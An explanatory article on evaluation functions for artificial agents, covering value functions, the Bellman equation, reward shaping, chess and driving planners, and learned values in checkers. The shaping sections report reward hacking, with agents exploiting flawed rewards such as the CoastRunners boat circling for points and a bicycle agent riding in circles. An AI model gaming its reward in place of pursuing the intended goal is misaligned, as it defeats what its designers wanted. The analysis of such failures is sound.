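# Evaluation functions in artificial agents: how they are hand-written or learned, and how far they carry across domains

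## What an evaluation function computes, and what its values depend on

An evaluation function is a rule that takes a situation, or a situation together with an action, and returns a number for how good it is with respect to some goal. Chess programs apply one to board positions, route planners to road junctions, robots to the positions of their joints and the objects around them, and language-model agents to partly finished work. Some of these functions are formulas written by a programmer, some are neural networks fitted to data, and some are calculated from the rules of the task. The term comes from game-playing programs. Neighbouring fields use "value function", "heuristic", "critic" or "reward model" for closely related objects, and the overlap between these terms causes much of the confusion in the subject.

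An agent, meaning a program or robot that acts, needs an evaluation function because it cannot follow every course of action to its end. Shannon estimated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that a typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120. He wrote that a machine examining one continuation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though the division gives about 10^106 years. A dictionary with the right move for every position is also impractical, because chess has about 10^43 positions.

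A perfect evaluation function exists for chess. The game has no chance element and no hidden information, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw under correct play, and could be scored +1, −1 or 0. Shannon knew of no simple way to compute these scores and doubted that anyone would find one. Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, does have a simple rule. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one under another, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move loses against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11) are an example. A machine with this rule can play perfectly by looking one move ahead, scoring the position after each legal move and choosing the best. For chess, Shannon settled for an approximate score, mostly a weighted count of the pieces. The machine looks a few moves ahead and uses this score to estimate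 how the game would turn out from there.

### The parts of a decision problem

Most work on the subject describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process, and Murphy's textbook-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the current definitions. A corridor small enough to solve by hand illustrates them. It has six cells in a row, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right. The agent stands in one cell, can step one cell left or right, and has to reach cell 6.

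The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the corridor, it is the number of the agent's cell. The action space is the set of actions the agent can take, in the form it must issue them. In the corridor, these are "left" and "right". The transition model, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. Transitions in the corridor are not random, and a step into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. The reward R(s, a) is the score for a single step. Entering cell 6 earns 1 and ends the run, and every other move earns 0. A policy π(a | s) is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, possibly with some randomness.

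"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore be defined to include any past information that affects what happens next. Murphy gives the example of a camera image of a door, which could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different action. An evaluation function that receives only the image must give all those places the same score. In principle, including the agent's whole history in the state always fixes this, but the number of states then becomes enormous.

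Lastly, the values depend on the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, and the return is the sum of all rewards from now on, discounted this way. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching rewards sooner. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away. One can also read γ as the chance that the interaction continues after each step.

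### State values, action values and the Bellman equation

The state value V(s) of a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows that policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage of a, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much the agent gains or loses on average by taking a once instead of following the policy from the start. The advantage is zero when averaged over the policy's own choices.

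Computing these numbers does not require adding up whole futures. The return from now equals the reward for this step plus γ times the return from the next step, so the value of each state has to agree with the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses that agreement:

```
V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · ( R(s,a) + γ · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · V(s') )
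```

For an agent that always acts as well as possible, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices. The star marks the best achievable values:

```
V*(s) = max_a ( R(s,a) + γ · Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · V*(s') )
```

With γ below 1, the best values are the only numbers that satisfy this equation in every state at once. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, we can find them by working back from cell 5. A step right from cell 5 earns 1 and ends the run, so cell 5 is worth 1. A step right from cell 4 earns nothing and leads to cell 5, so cell 4 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In the same way, cell 3 is worth 0.81, cell 2 is worth 0.729 and cell 1 is worth 0.656. The equation takes the maximum over both actions, so we also have to check "left". From cell 4, a step left would give 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is less than the 0.9 from a step right.

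Value iteration computes the same numbers by starting every cell at 0 and repeatedly recalculating all of them from the equation. The first sweep gives the correct value for cell 5, the second for cell 4, and by the fifth every value is correct. Murphy gives a general guarantee that each sweep leaves the largest error at no more than γ times its previous size. In the corridor, that error starts at 1 and falls to 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 and then 0. Temporal-difference learning, which trains an estimate on the steps an agent takes, works towards the same kind of agreement between the values of successive states, but doesn't need the transition model.

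The values depend on the choice of γ. With γ = 1, every cell in the corridor is worth 1 because the agent can always get to cell 6 eventually, so the agent can't use the values to choose which way to step. With γ = 0, only cell 5 has a nonzero value.

The values also depend on the policy. If the agent chooses left or right by tossing a coin at every step, the equation with the average in it gives 0.174, 0.212, 0.298, 0.450 and 0.703 for cells 1 to 5. In cell 5 the action value of "right" is still 1, while that of "left" is 0.9 × 0.450 = 0.405, so the advantages are +0.297 and −0.297. The corridor and the reward are unchanged, but cell 1 has lost almost three quarters of its value because the agent now moves at random.

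An agent with action values can take the action with the highest value, but an agent with state values must first work out where each action leads, which requires a transition model or a simulator. However, a table of action values has a column for each action, so it goes out of date as soon as the set of actions changes. After such a change, the agent can at least still look up values in a table of state values.

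### Reward, value, utility and goal

Goals, rewards and values are often confused. A goal is what the designer wants, usually stated in words, such as "get to cell 6". A reward is a number given for one step, and a value is a forecast of the rewards still to come. For example, stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 earns a reward of 0 but leads to a state with a value of 0.9.

Many different rewards can express the same goal. If the agent instead receives a reward of −1 for every step, with no discount, cells 1 to 5 have values of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1. The order of the cells and the best policy stay the same, but the values are very different, so comparing scores from two evaluation functions means little without knowing the rewards and discount behind each. A reward can also fail to match the goal. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and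 may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Designers can move information about future rewards from the value into the immediate reward. In a method Murphy describes, they pick any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If Φ is the table of best values for the corridor, a step right earns exactly 0 in every cell and a step left from cell 3 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward walks straight to cell 6. In a deterministic world like this one, the new reward equals the advantage.

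The term "utility" comes from decision theory, where it means a number assigned to each whole outcome so that a rational agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. An agent that picks the policy with the highest expected return is maximising expected utility, with the return as the utility. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, but whether every goal can be described this way is still disputed.

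*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the claim precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences over courses of events and over gambles between them. It gives axioms that are necessary and sufficient for a reward on single steps to express those preferences. They include the four classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: any two options are comparable, preferences do not form cycles, mixing the same third option into two options does not reverse the preference between them, and a small enough probability can offset any outcome, however good or bad.

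*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that preferences can satisfy these four axioms and depend only on the current state, yet still not be expressible as a sum of rewards. Adding an additivity axiom guarantees that they are. Without it, the agent needs two signals, one that adds to reward and one that multiplies it.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that writing a goal as a reward rules out options that cannot be compared and goods that cannot be traded off. For example, a delivery robot's owner might accept no added risk to a pedestrian for any number of parcels. No finite penalty can express that preference, because enough parcels will always outweigh it. The restriction matters little for a board game or a corridor, where it seems worth accepting to have one number to maximise, but it is a real assumption for goals that people state in words.

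A more ordinary difficulty, which can be fixed, is that the goal may depend on the past. Suppose cell 1 holds a key and cell 6 gives a reward only to an agent carrying it. A score based on the cell alone can't be right. With the key, cell 3 is worth 0.81 as before. Without it, the agent must walk two cells left and then five cells right, so cell 3 is worth 0.9^6 = 0.531. Adding "has the key" to the state fixes the problem but doubles the number of states. The key also changes the order of the cells. Without it, cell 5 (0.430) is worth less than cell 2 (0.590), the reverse of their order with the key.

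### Changing the corridor one thing at a time

An evaluation function made for one task often has to serve in another. The corridor example shows exactly what goes wrong when it does. The table gives the best values in the original corridor and in three altered versions, followed by the coin-tossing agent's values in the original.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
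| Original corridor | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | goal |
| Goal moved to cell 1 | goal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Door shut between cells 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | goal |
| "Two cells right" replaces "one cell right" | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | goal |
| Original corridor, coin-tossing agent | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.703 | goal |

Suppose the agent keeps the table of values from the original corridor, knows the new rewards and the new effects of its actions, and looks one step ahead. With the goal in cell 1, the old table ranks the cells almost in reverse order. An agent that starts in cell 2 moves to cell 1 and gets the reward. From any other cell, it ends up moving back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever, because those cells have the highest values in the old table and cell 6, where runs used to end, has a value of 0.

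With the door shut, the old values for cells 1 to 3 are badly wrong, because the true values are 0. The agent walks up to the door and stays there, but it loses nothing, since no reward is available on that side. The error matters if we add a hatch at the left end of the corridor, so that a step left from cell 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the run. While the door is open, the hatch changes none of the best values, because walking to cell 6 is better from every cell. Once the door is shut, the hatch offers the only reward available from cells 1 to 3, but an agent with the old table still walks to the door and misses it.

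With the new action, the goal and walls stay the same, but the agent now moves exactly two cells when it goes right and still one cell when it goes left. From cell 4 it reaches the goal in one move. From cell 5 a move right would overshoot, so the end wall blocks it, and the quickest route is one cell left and then two cells right. Cell 5 is therefore worth 0.9 and cell 4 is worth 1, although cell 5 is nearer to the goal. Cell 3 is likewise worth less than cell 2, because the agent needs three moves from cell 3 and only two from cell 2. A hand-written rule that scores nearer cells higher ranks both pairs wrongly, and so does a table learned in the original corridor.

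How much harm the mistake does depends on whether the agent may try the overshooting move in cell 5 and stay put. If it may, the old table ranks that move highest, because its values give 0.9 × 1 for staying and 0.9 × 0.9 for stepping left. An agent that starts in cell 1, 3 or 5 then never reaches the goal. If the rules forbid the move in cell 5, the agent has to step left, and it reaches the goal from every cell as fast as possible. The table's ranking is just as wrong in both cases. Wrong values do harm only where they change which action ranks highest, so the size of the error in an evaluation function doesn't measure the harm it does.

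The best value of a cell in all these corridors is 0.9^(d − 1), where d is the fewest moves to the goal, however the goal, the door and the actions change. If there is no route, the value is 0. "Nearer is better" is therefore a reliable rule only if distance is counted in moves rather than cells. The formula carries over from one corridor to another, but d has to be recalculated from the goal, the walls and the available moves.

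The values in the coin-tossing row are lower but come in the same order because, in this corridor, every route from cell 4 to the goal passes through cell 5. With the hatch open again, the coin-tossing agent's values become 0.412, 0.359, 0.387, 0.500 and 0.725. Cell 1, the worst place for a competent agent, is now better than cells 2 and 3, because a random walker there has an even chance of leaving through the hatch on its next step. Shannon made a related observation about chess. Between players who never err, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one, but in practice it is easy to win when a queen ahead and may be very hard when a pawn ahead. A graded score makes sense only for players who make mistakes, and the right grading depends on which mistakes they make.

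### Five kinds of change

Each symbol in the Bellman equation stands for something that can differ between the task an evaluation function was developed for and the task it is applied to, so the equation shows possible sources of error.

- New states: the function has to score situations that its author or its data never covered. If someone adds a cell 0 at the left end of the original corridor, the old table has no entry for it, while the formula 0.9^(5 − cell) gives 0.590, which is correct.
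- New goals: the reward changes and the world stays as it was, as when the goal moves to cell 1.
- New rules of the world: the same action in the same state leads somewhere else. The shut door is an example, and so is a slippery floor.
- New action space: the agent can issue different actions, as when a move of two cells replaces a step of one.
- New policy: the task is the same, but the agent that acts in it has become better or worse, or simply behaves differently.

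*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) gives a finer list of the ways two tasks can differ, with examples from a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Changing where the car starts, or the range of positions and speeds, counts as new states. Describing the car by its speed alone also counts as new states, somewhat awkwardly, since it changes the kind of input the function receives. Moving the finish line or rewarding the car according to its distance from the line is a new goal, a stronger motor or a different surface is a new rule of the world, and disabling the neutral gear is a new action space. The list reasonably leaves out a new policy, since it compares tasks and a policy is not part of a task, but a list for evaluation functions should include it because V and Q depend on the policy.

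If a domain is a family of tasks with one kind of state, one action space and one set of rules, only some of these changes put the agent in a new domain. New rules, new actions or a new kind of state do, but a new goal, a new policy or an unfamiliar state of the usual kind does not. Murphy makes similar distinctions between tasks that differ only in their goal and tasks that also differ in their dynamics, and between generalisation across the states of one environment and generalisation across environments. An evaluation function can do well at one kind of generalisation and fail at the other, so the claim that it does not generalise is too vague to test unless it specifies the kind of change.

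In practice, the changes also occur together. Taylor and Stone point out that when the actions and the description of the state differ, the transition model and the reward must differ too, because they are functions of states and actions. A change can also be hard to notice when the labels stay the same. If the car on the hill faces the other way, the actions called "forward" and "backward" swap effects, and an agent using the old action values chooses the wrong pedal until someone maps the old actions to the new ones.

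## Evaluation functions written by hand

To write an evaluation function by hand, a designer picks features of the state that seem to matter for the goal and gives each a weight. The function then adds up the weighted features. The total will be wrong in some states, so the program also searches ahead and applies the function to the states it could reach. Chess programs combined hand-written evaluation functions with search in this way for half a century.

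### Features, weights and search

Shannon proposed a formula that scores a position from White's side. If Δ stands for White's number minus Black's, it comes to this:

```
score = 200·ΔK + 9·ΔQ + 5·ΔR + 3·(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP
       − 0.5·(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1·ΔM + further terms
```

The first line counts kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights (N) and pawns. D, S and I count weak pawns: doubled (two on one file), backward (left behind their neighbours) and isolated (no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file). M is the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 only has to exceed everything else combined, so that losing the king outweighs any gain. The piece values were common knowledge among chess players, and Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 rough estimates.

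In one position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and Black has a king on g8, a rook on b2 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn. The kings and rooks cancel out. Black has one more pawn (−1), but the pawn on a7 is isolated (+0.5). White has 20 legal moves and Black would have 22 (−0.2). The total is −0.7, which puts Black slightly ahead by the formula, but White can checkmate at once by moving the rook to d8. Black's own pawns block the king's escape, and the black rook can't block the check or capture the white rook.

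No term in the formula describes a trapped king. Shannon preferred to find such things by search rather than keep adding terms. The program plays out each of its moves and each reply, then scores the resulting positions. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, so it picks the move whose lowest score is highest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies to them leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leaves +1.

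Search can also cause errors if it stops in the middle of an exchange. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White is a queen ahead for one move, and the formula gives +9 even though Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore wanted the program to keep searching until no piece was attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defended it, up to a limit of about ten moves. He also wanted it to skip pointless moves, because searching every line three moves deep for each side would take about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond each.

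IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, took this design much further. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe an evaluation function that recognises roughly 8,000 patterns and adds up their values. The team set most of these values by hand, with some help from automated analysis. The machine also examined about 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips, so its win doesn't show how much of its strength came from the evaluation function. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, kept a purely hand-written function until 2020, when its developers added a neural network.

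### Rewards and shaping bonuses

A designer can also write the reward and let the agent learn the values by trial and error. The simplest reward is given only for reaching the goal, but an agent that starts out moving at random may almost never get there, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add shaping bonuses, which are small extra rewards for apparent progress.

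These bonuses can easily produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose the agent in the six-cell corridor gets an extra 0.3 for every step to the right, with γ = 0.9 as before. From cell 5, finishing now earns 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. Stepping left to cell 4 and back again, forever, earns 0.3 on every second step, which comes to 0.9 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.42, so the best policy is never to finish. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a real case in which designers rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for progress towards the goal, and it rode in circles.

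Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) from the previous section, where Φ is called the potential, never has this effect. The reason is visible when we add up the discounted bonuses along a run through states s0, s1, s2 and so on:

```
[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + ... = −Φ(s0)
```

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The last term shrinks to zero if the run goes on forever (with γ below 1 and Φ bounded), and is zero if the run ends in a state whose potential is zero. The sum is then −Φ(s0), whatever the agent does. Every action value in a state falls by the same amount, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

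We can check this in the corridor. Let Φ be 0.3 times the cell number, except in cell 6, where the run ends and Φ is 0. A step right from cell 4 earns a bonus of 0.15, and the step back earns −0.42. An agent that starts in cell 4 and shuttles between the two cells forever collects a discounted total of −1.2 in bonuses. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects the same total, so the two agents' returns differ only in the original reward.

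Conversely, any bonus on steps that doesn't have this form changes the best policy in some world. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* point out that this depends on being free to choose the transitions. In a particular world, a bonus of another form may leave the best policy unchanged. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 per step right is safe, and the best policy starts to change at about 0.27. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

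The best-known failed bonus comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted their agent to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes how the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. The agent collected these points again on every lap of the lagoon, whereas potential-based bonuses cancel, apart from discounting, when an agent returns to the state it started from. The theorem guarantees only that shaping does no damage, so an agent will still learn the wrong thing if the underlying reward is wrong.

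### Hand-written scores for driving

Hand-written evaluation functions are still used outside games and toy problems. Driving is a good test of how well they work there, because many researchers justified learned planners by claiming that written rules don't generalise. nuPlan is a driving simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. In its closed-loop tests, the planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds and gets a score from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The other cars either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car.

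*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compares learned planners with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that speeds a car up towards a target speed and slows it as the gap to the car ahead closes. The IDM beat every learned planner in the comparison. The paper also introduces PDM-Closed, which combines five target speeds with three lane positions to make 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant speed, then scores it on compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. The car follows the path with the best score, but brakes hard if even that path leads to a collision within two seconds.

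PDM-Closed scored 93 with recorded traffic and 92 with reactive traffic, while the best learned planner scored 73 and 72. A version with a learned forecaster won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. The forecaster changed only the part of the path beyond two seconds, which the simulator's steering controller ignores, so the hand-written scoring function alone determined how the car drove.

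The result is impressive but limited in scope. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own metric, so their planner chose paths by nearly the same criteria used to grade it. The planner had a detailed map and the true position of every object, and it could not change lanes. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, adds that the reactive cars follow a version of IDM, which may unfairly favour a planner that makes the same assumptions.

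Learned planners have since caught up on the standard test. The table combines results from Dauner and colleagues with more recent ones from *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows results on interPlan, a set of unusual and highly interactive scenarios.

| Planner | How it chooses a path | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | car-following formula | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
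| PlanCNN | learned | 73 | 72 | – |
| PDM-Closed | hand-written score | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| FlowDrive | learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | learned | – | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | hand-written score over two planners' proposals | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW, which learned by reinforcement learning, now beats PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. The reactive test was also biased toward rule-based planners. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM cars with a learned model of human drivers and found that the strengths of learned planners showed more clearly. However, *RAD-LAD* (2026) attributes some of PDM-Closed's trouble with rare scenarios to its fixed design, and reports that a newer rule-based planner, which can replan its route, does significantly better.

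The highest scores in the table belong to a combination. Mosaic takes one path from PDM-Closed and one from a version of FlowDrive with hand-written post-processing, and a written function picks between them:

```
score = collision × drivable area × direction × progress gate
        × (7·time to collision + 5·progress + 2·comfort) / 14
```

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and because the score is a product, a zero for any safety term makes the whole score zero. In a plain sum like Shannon's, enough comfort could offset a crash. A grazing contact still scores near 1 on the collision term, but a separate check rejects any path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds. Le Large and colleagues counted 25 at-fault collisions for each planner on its own and 16 for the combination, without retraining either planner. Hand-written scores are now also used in training. *Learning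 from Mistakes* (2026) includes in its comparison Plan-R1, a learned planner refined with rule-based rewards.

These results show why designers still write evaluation functions by hand. Anyone can break a score into its terms and see which one decided it, as with the −0.7 above. Shannon noted that changing a few coefficients changes a program's style of play. PDM-Closed needed no training, whereas Dauner and colleagues trained their learned planners on about 177,000 scenarios. But it was slower to run than PlanCNN, taking 91 milliseconds per decision instead of 43.

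### How far the features carry

A hand-written function can score only what its features describe, and those features are usually specific to one domain. Shannon's chess formula needs queens, pawns and files, so it can't score a position in Go. A driving score likewise needs lanes, a drivable area and a time to collision, none of which apply to a robot arm in a kitchen. The method of listing features, weighting them and searching carries over to a new domain, but someone has to write a new list of features. Language models now write some of these heuristics.

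Within a domain, the weights can become wrong while the features keep their meaning. This happens even within a single game of chess. An exposed king is a weakness until the endgame, when most of the pieces are gone, and Shannon expected to need different programs for the opening, the middle game and the endgame. A small change of rules can have the same effect. Shannon considered a version of chess in which players may pass, and proved that White can then always get at least a draw. The formula's terms can all still be computed in that version, but positions lost only because a player has to move are no longer lost, and the formula gives them the same scores as before.

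*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) is a good test of the middle case, where the vocabulary stays the same and the conditions change. Look built sixteen textbook planners by combining four ways of finding a path with four ways of driving along it, and tuned their weights on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. Look then moved the planners, with their weights unchanged, to HUGSIM, a simulator with photorealistic camera images. There they replaced the learned planner inside UniAD, a model that goes from camera images to a driving path. They relied on UniAD's imperfect perception, without a detailed map or true object positions.

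Nine of the sixteen hand-written evaluation functions scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower, though only six of the gains and two of the losses were larger than two standard errors. The best raised the driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car in the way, it hit the car 13 times, compared with 31 for UniAD's planner. It did no better than UniAD's planner against cars that steered at the agent. One learned model, WA-JEPA, scored higher on the same scenarios, at 44.9.

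The features carried over to a new simulator and to much noisier input, but the weights were less reliable. One of the four driving methods, with the weights from nuScenes, barely accelerated from its starting speed and completed little of the route. The ranking also changed between benchmarks. The winner on HUGSIM scored 81.6 on nuPlan's standard scenarios, against 90.0 for the best of the sixteen there, partly because planners that search for their own path tend to cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises. The rules generalised about as well as the learned planner they replaced, and often better, as long as the new setting still had cars, lanes and free space.

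### A utility function for an open world

In chess and in driving, the designer knows in advance what kinds of things the agent will meet. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that without this knowledge, no one can write a fixed utility function for an agent that has to pursue a complex goal. Millidge is criticizing a common picture of advanced AI, in which a planner imagines possible futures and a separate, unchanging function ranks them. Millidge's example is an agent that should maximise the number of paperclips in the reachable universe. The goal is easy to state, but the function also needs an input, and Millidge sees two candidates.

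First, the function could take the agent's observations as its input. The designer would then have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors. The agent would also get credit only for the paperclips in view, so it would do best to keep looking at the ones it has, because looking away to make more would lower its score. And if the agent gained or lost a sensor, the function would no longer fit its input.

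The second candidate for the function's input is the agent's internal estimate of the state of the world. This estimate can include paperclips that are out of sight, and it depends less on particular sensors. But an agent that keeps learning may reorganise its internal concepts, which would make the inputs meaningless to a function written for the old ones. Even if the concepts eventually settle, the designer would have to understand them before the agent exists. Millidge concludes that the agent will need a learned utility function, but admits that this argument is not a proof. The argument doesn't apply to chess and Go, because their rules fix both the goal and the concepts used to describe the game.

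The part about observations seems weaker than the part about internal state. A function of everything the agent has seen so far, rather than only its present view, wouldn't reward staring. But counting paperclips from that history would require a model of the world, which returns us to the second candidate.

Readers raised several objections. One complained that Millidge conflates reward, value, utility and goals. A second, who called the point a nitpick, wrote that AIXI, the theoretical agent Millidge uses as the standard example, has no utility function. It receives rewards through an input channel and predicts them. The correction is fair, but it only shifts the difficulty, because someone still has to decide what sends the rewards through that channel.

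Another reader agreed that utility should be learned but disputed Millidge's suggestion that if the planner pushes the function into situations where it breaks down, the agent's behaviour will become incoherent, which would limit the harm it can do. The reader answered that an agent making the best decisions under any utility function, however strange, acts coherently. A function that has collapsed into rewarding certain sensor readings would produce a capable agent with a bizarre goal. This objection seems right to the extent that the broken function still ranks outcomes consistently, and it narrows the original claim. A person can write a fixed utility function for an open world, but it is hard to write one that keeps referring to paperclips.

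Look's planners avoid the problem in practice by applying hand-written costs to a short, fixed list of outputs from a learned perception system, such as tracked cars, forecasts and road masks. This works because nobody retrains the perception system. If UniAD went on learning and began to divide up the road differently, someone would have to rewrite the costs or learn a translation from the new concepts to the old. Millidge's argument is therefore persuasive for agents whose concepts keep changing, but much less so for agents whose designers can keep the concepts fixed.

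## Evaluation functions learned from play and data

A designer who can't say how much a doubled pawn matters in chess can have a program estimate it from data. Training pairs each state with a target number and adjusts the function's weights to move its output towards that target. The target can come from the result of a run, the program's own estimate for the next state, or a stronger player's judgement.

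### Three sources of targets

In Monte Carlo training, the agent finishes a run, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state it visited, and moves its estimate for that state part of the way towards the total. Temporal-difference (TD) training doesn't wait for the end. It adjusts the estimate after every step and uses the estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the run:

```
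V(s) ← V(s) + α · [ r + γ·V(s') − V(s) ]
```

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the part in square brackets is the TD error. Suppose an agent in the six-cell corridor, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, values cell 4 at 0.2 and cell 5 at 0.6. It steps right from cell 4 and gets no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, the TD error is 0.34, and the new estimate for cell 4 is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.37. Under Monte Carlo training, the agent would first walk on to cell 6, find that its return from cell 4 was 0.9, and raise the estimate to 0.55.

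Monte Carlo targets are right on average but noisy. The coin-tossing agent's average return from cell 4 is 0.450, but single runs give anything from 0.9 down to almost nothing, with a standard deviation of 0.35. If the estimates for cells 3 and 5 are already correct, the TD target is always either 0.27 or 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.18. But TD targets are biased as long as the neighbouring estimates are wrong. If every estimate starts at 0, the first run to the goal changes only cell 5, because every earlier step had a target of 0. An agent that always walks straight to the goal needs one more run to update each cell further back, and over long tasks the errors can build up. TD(λ) methods range from pure TD at λ = 0 to Monte Carlo at λ = 1.

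Both methods estimate values for the policy that produced the data. With more runs, the coin-tossing agent's estimate for cell 4 settles near 0.450, although a competent agent would get 0.9. Q-learning, a TD method for action values, avoids this by using r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) as its target, where the maximum is over the next actions a′. It can learn the best values from the coin-tosser's runs if they include every action in every state often enough. However, taking the maximum tends to select overestimates, which is another source of bias.

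A stronger evaluator, such as a deep search or a larger network, can supply the target directly. This removes most of the noise, and the positions can come from anyone's games. But the learner copies the evaluator's mistakes, and good scores may take a lot of computation.

An expert's choices give weaker information, because they show only which of two states is better. Suppose a chess master picks a move that leaves them with one pawn fewer but eight more legal moves than the alternative. Shannon's weights score the chosen position 0.2 lower than the other (0.8 − 1 = −0.2), contrary to the master's choice. Training would raise the weight on mobility or lower the weight on pawns until eight moves outweigh one pawn. Any function that puts the states in the right order fits such data equally well. The right order is enough for choosing a move in chess, but a backgammon program averages over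 dice rolls, so it also needs an estimate of how much better one state is than another.

### From checkers to backgammon

Comparing successive estimates was the first of these ideas to be used in a working program. Arthur Samuel of IBM used it in a checkers program that he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* in 1959. He first tried plain memory, having the program store some 53,000 positions with their look-ahead scores and reuse the scores when those positions came up again. The program learned to play good openings and to recognise most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that a real improvement there would take at least 20 times as many positions.

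The stored scores also caused the problem that arises in the corridor when γ = 1. With two kings against one, almost every position is a win, so the program found a win whichever move it considered, and the scores did not favor the direct route. Samuel therefore reduced each score slightly for every move of look-ahead, which works like a discount.

The second version of the program generalised from its experience. It scored each position with a weighted sum of 16 terms, which it selected from 38 that Samuel had written, plus a separate term for the advantage in pieces. After each move it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the one look-ahead now gave the current position. If the new score was higher, the terms that had counted in the program's favour had probably deserved more weight. The program tracked how often each term's sign matched the sign of the difference between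 the two scores, and set the weights from these correlations. It also replaced the least useful term about once every eight moves.

Training a program to make successive scores agree isn't enough to teach it to win, because giving every position the same score would make them agree perfectly. Samuel therefore computed the piece advantage separately and didn't let learning change it. He regarded this term as part of the definition of the task. If its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

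After 8 to 10 hours of machine play, Samuel's checkers program could beat him. It could not invent new terms for its evaluation function, and Samuel had failed to define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use. He also used masters' published games to set the weights. For each feature, he counted how often its value was higher after the master's move than after the rejected moves, and how often it was lower, and used the balance between the two counts as the weight. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) replaced the weighted sum with tables of feature combinations, which Samuel thought much superior, but the program still couldn't outplay masters.

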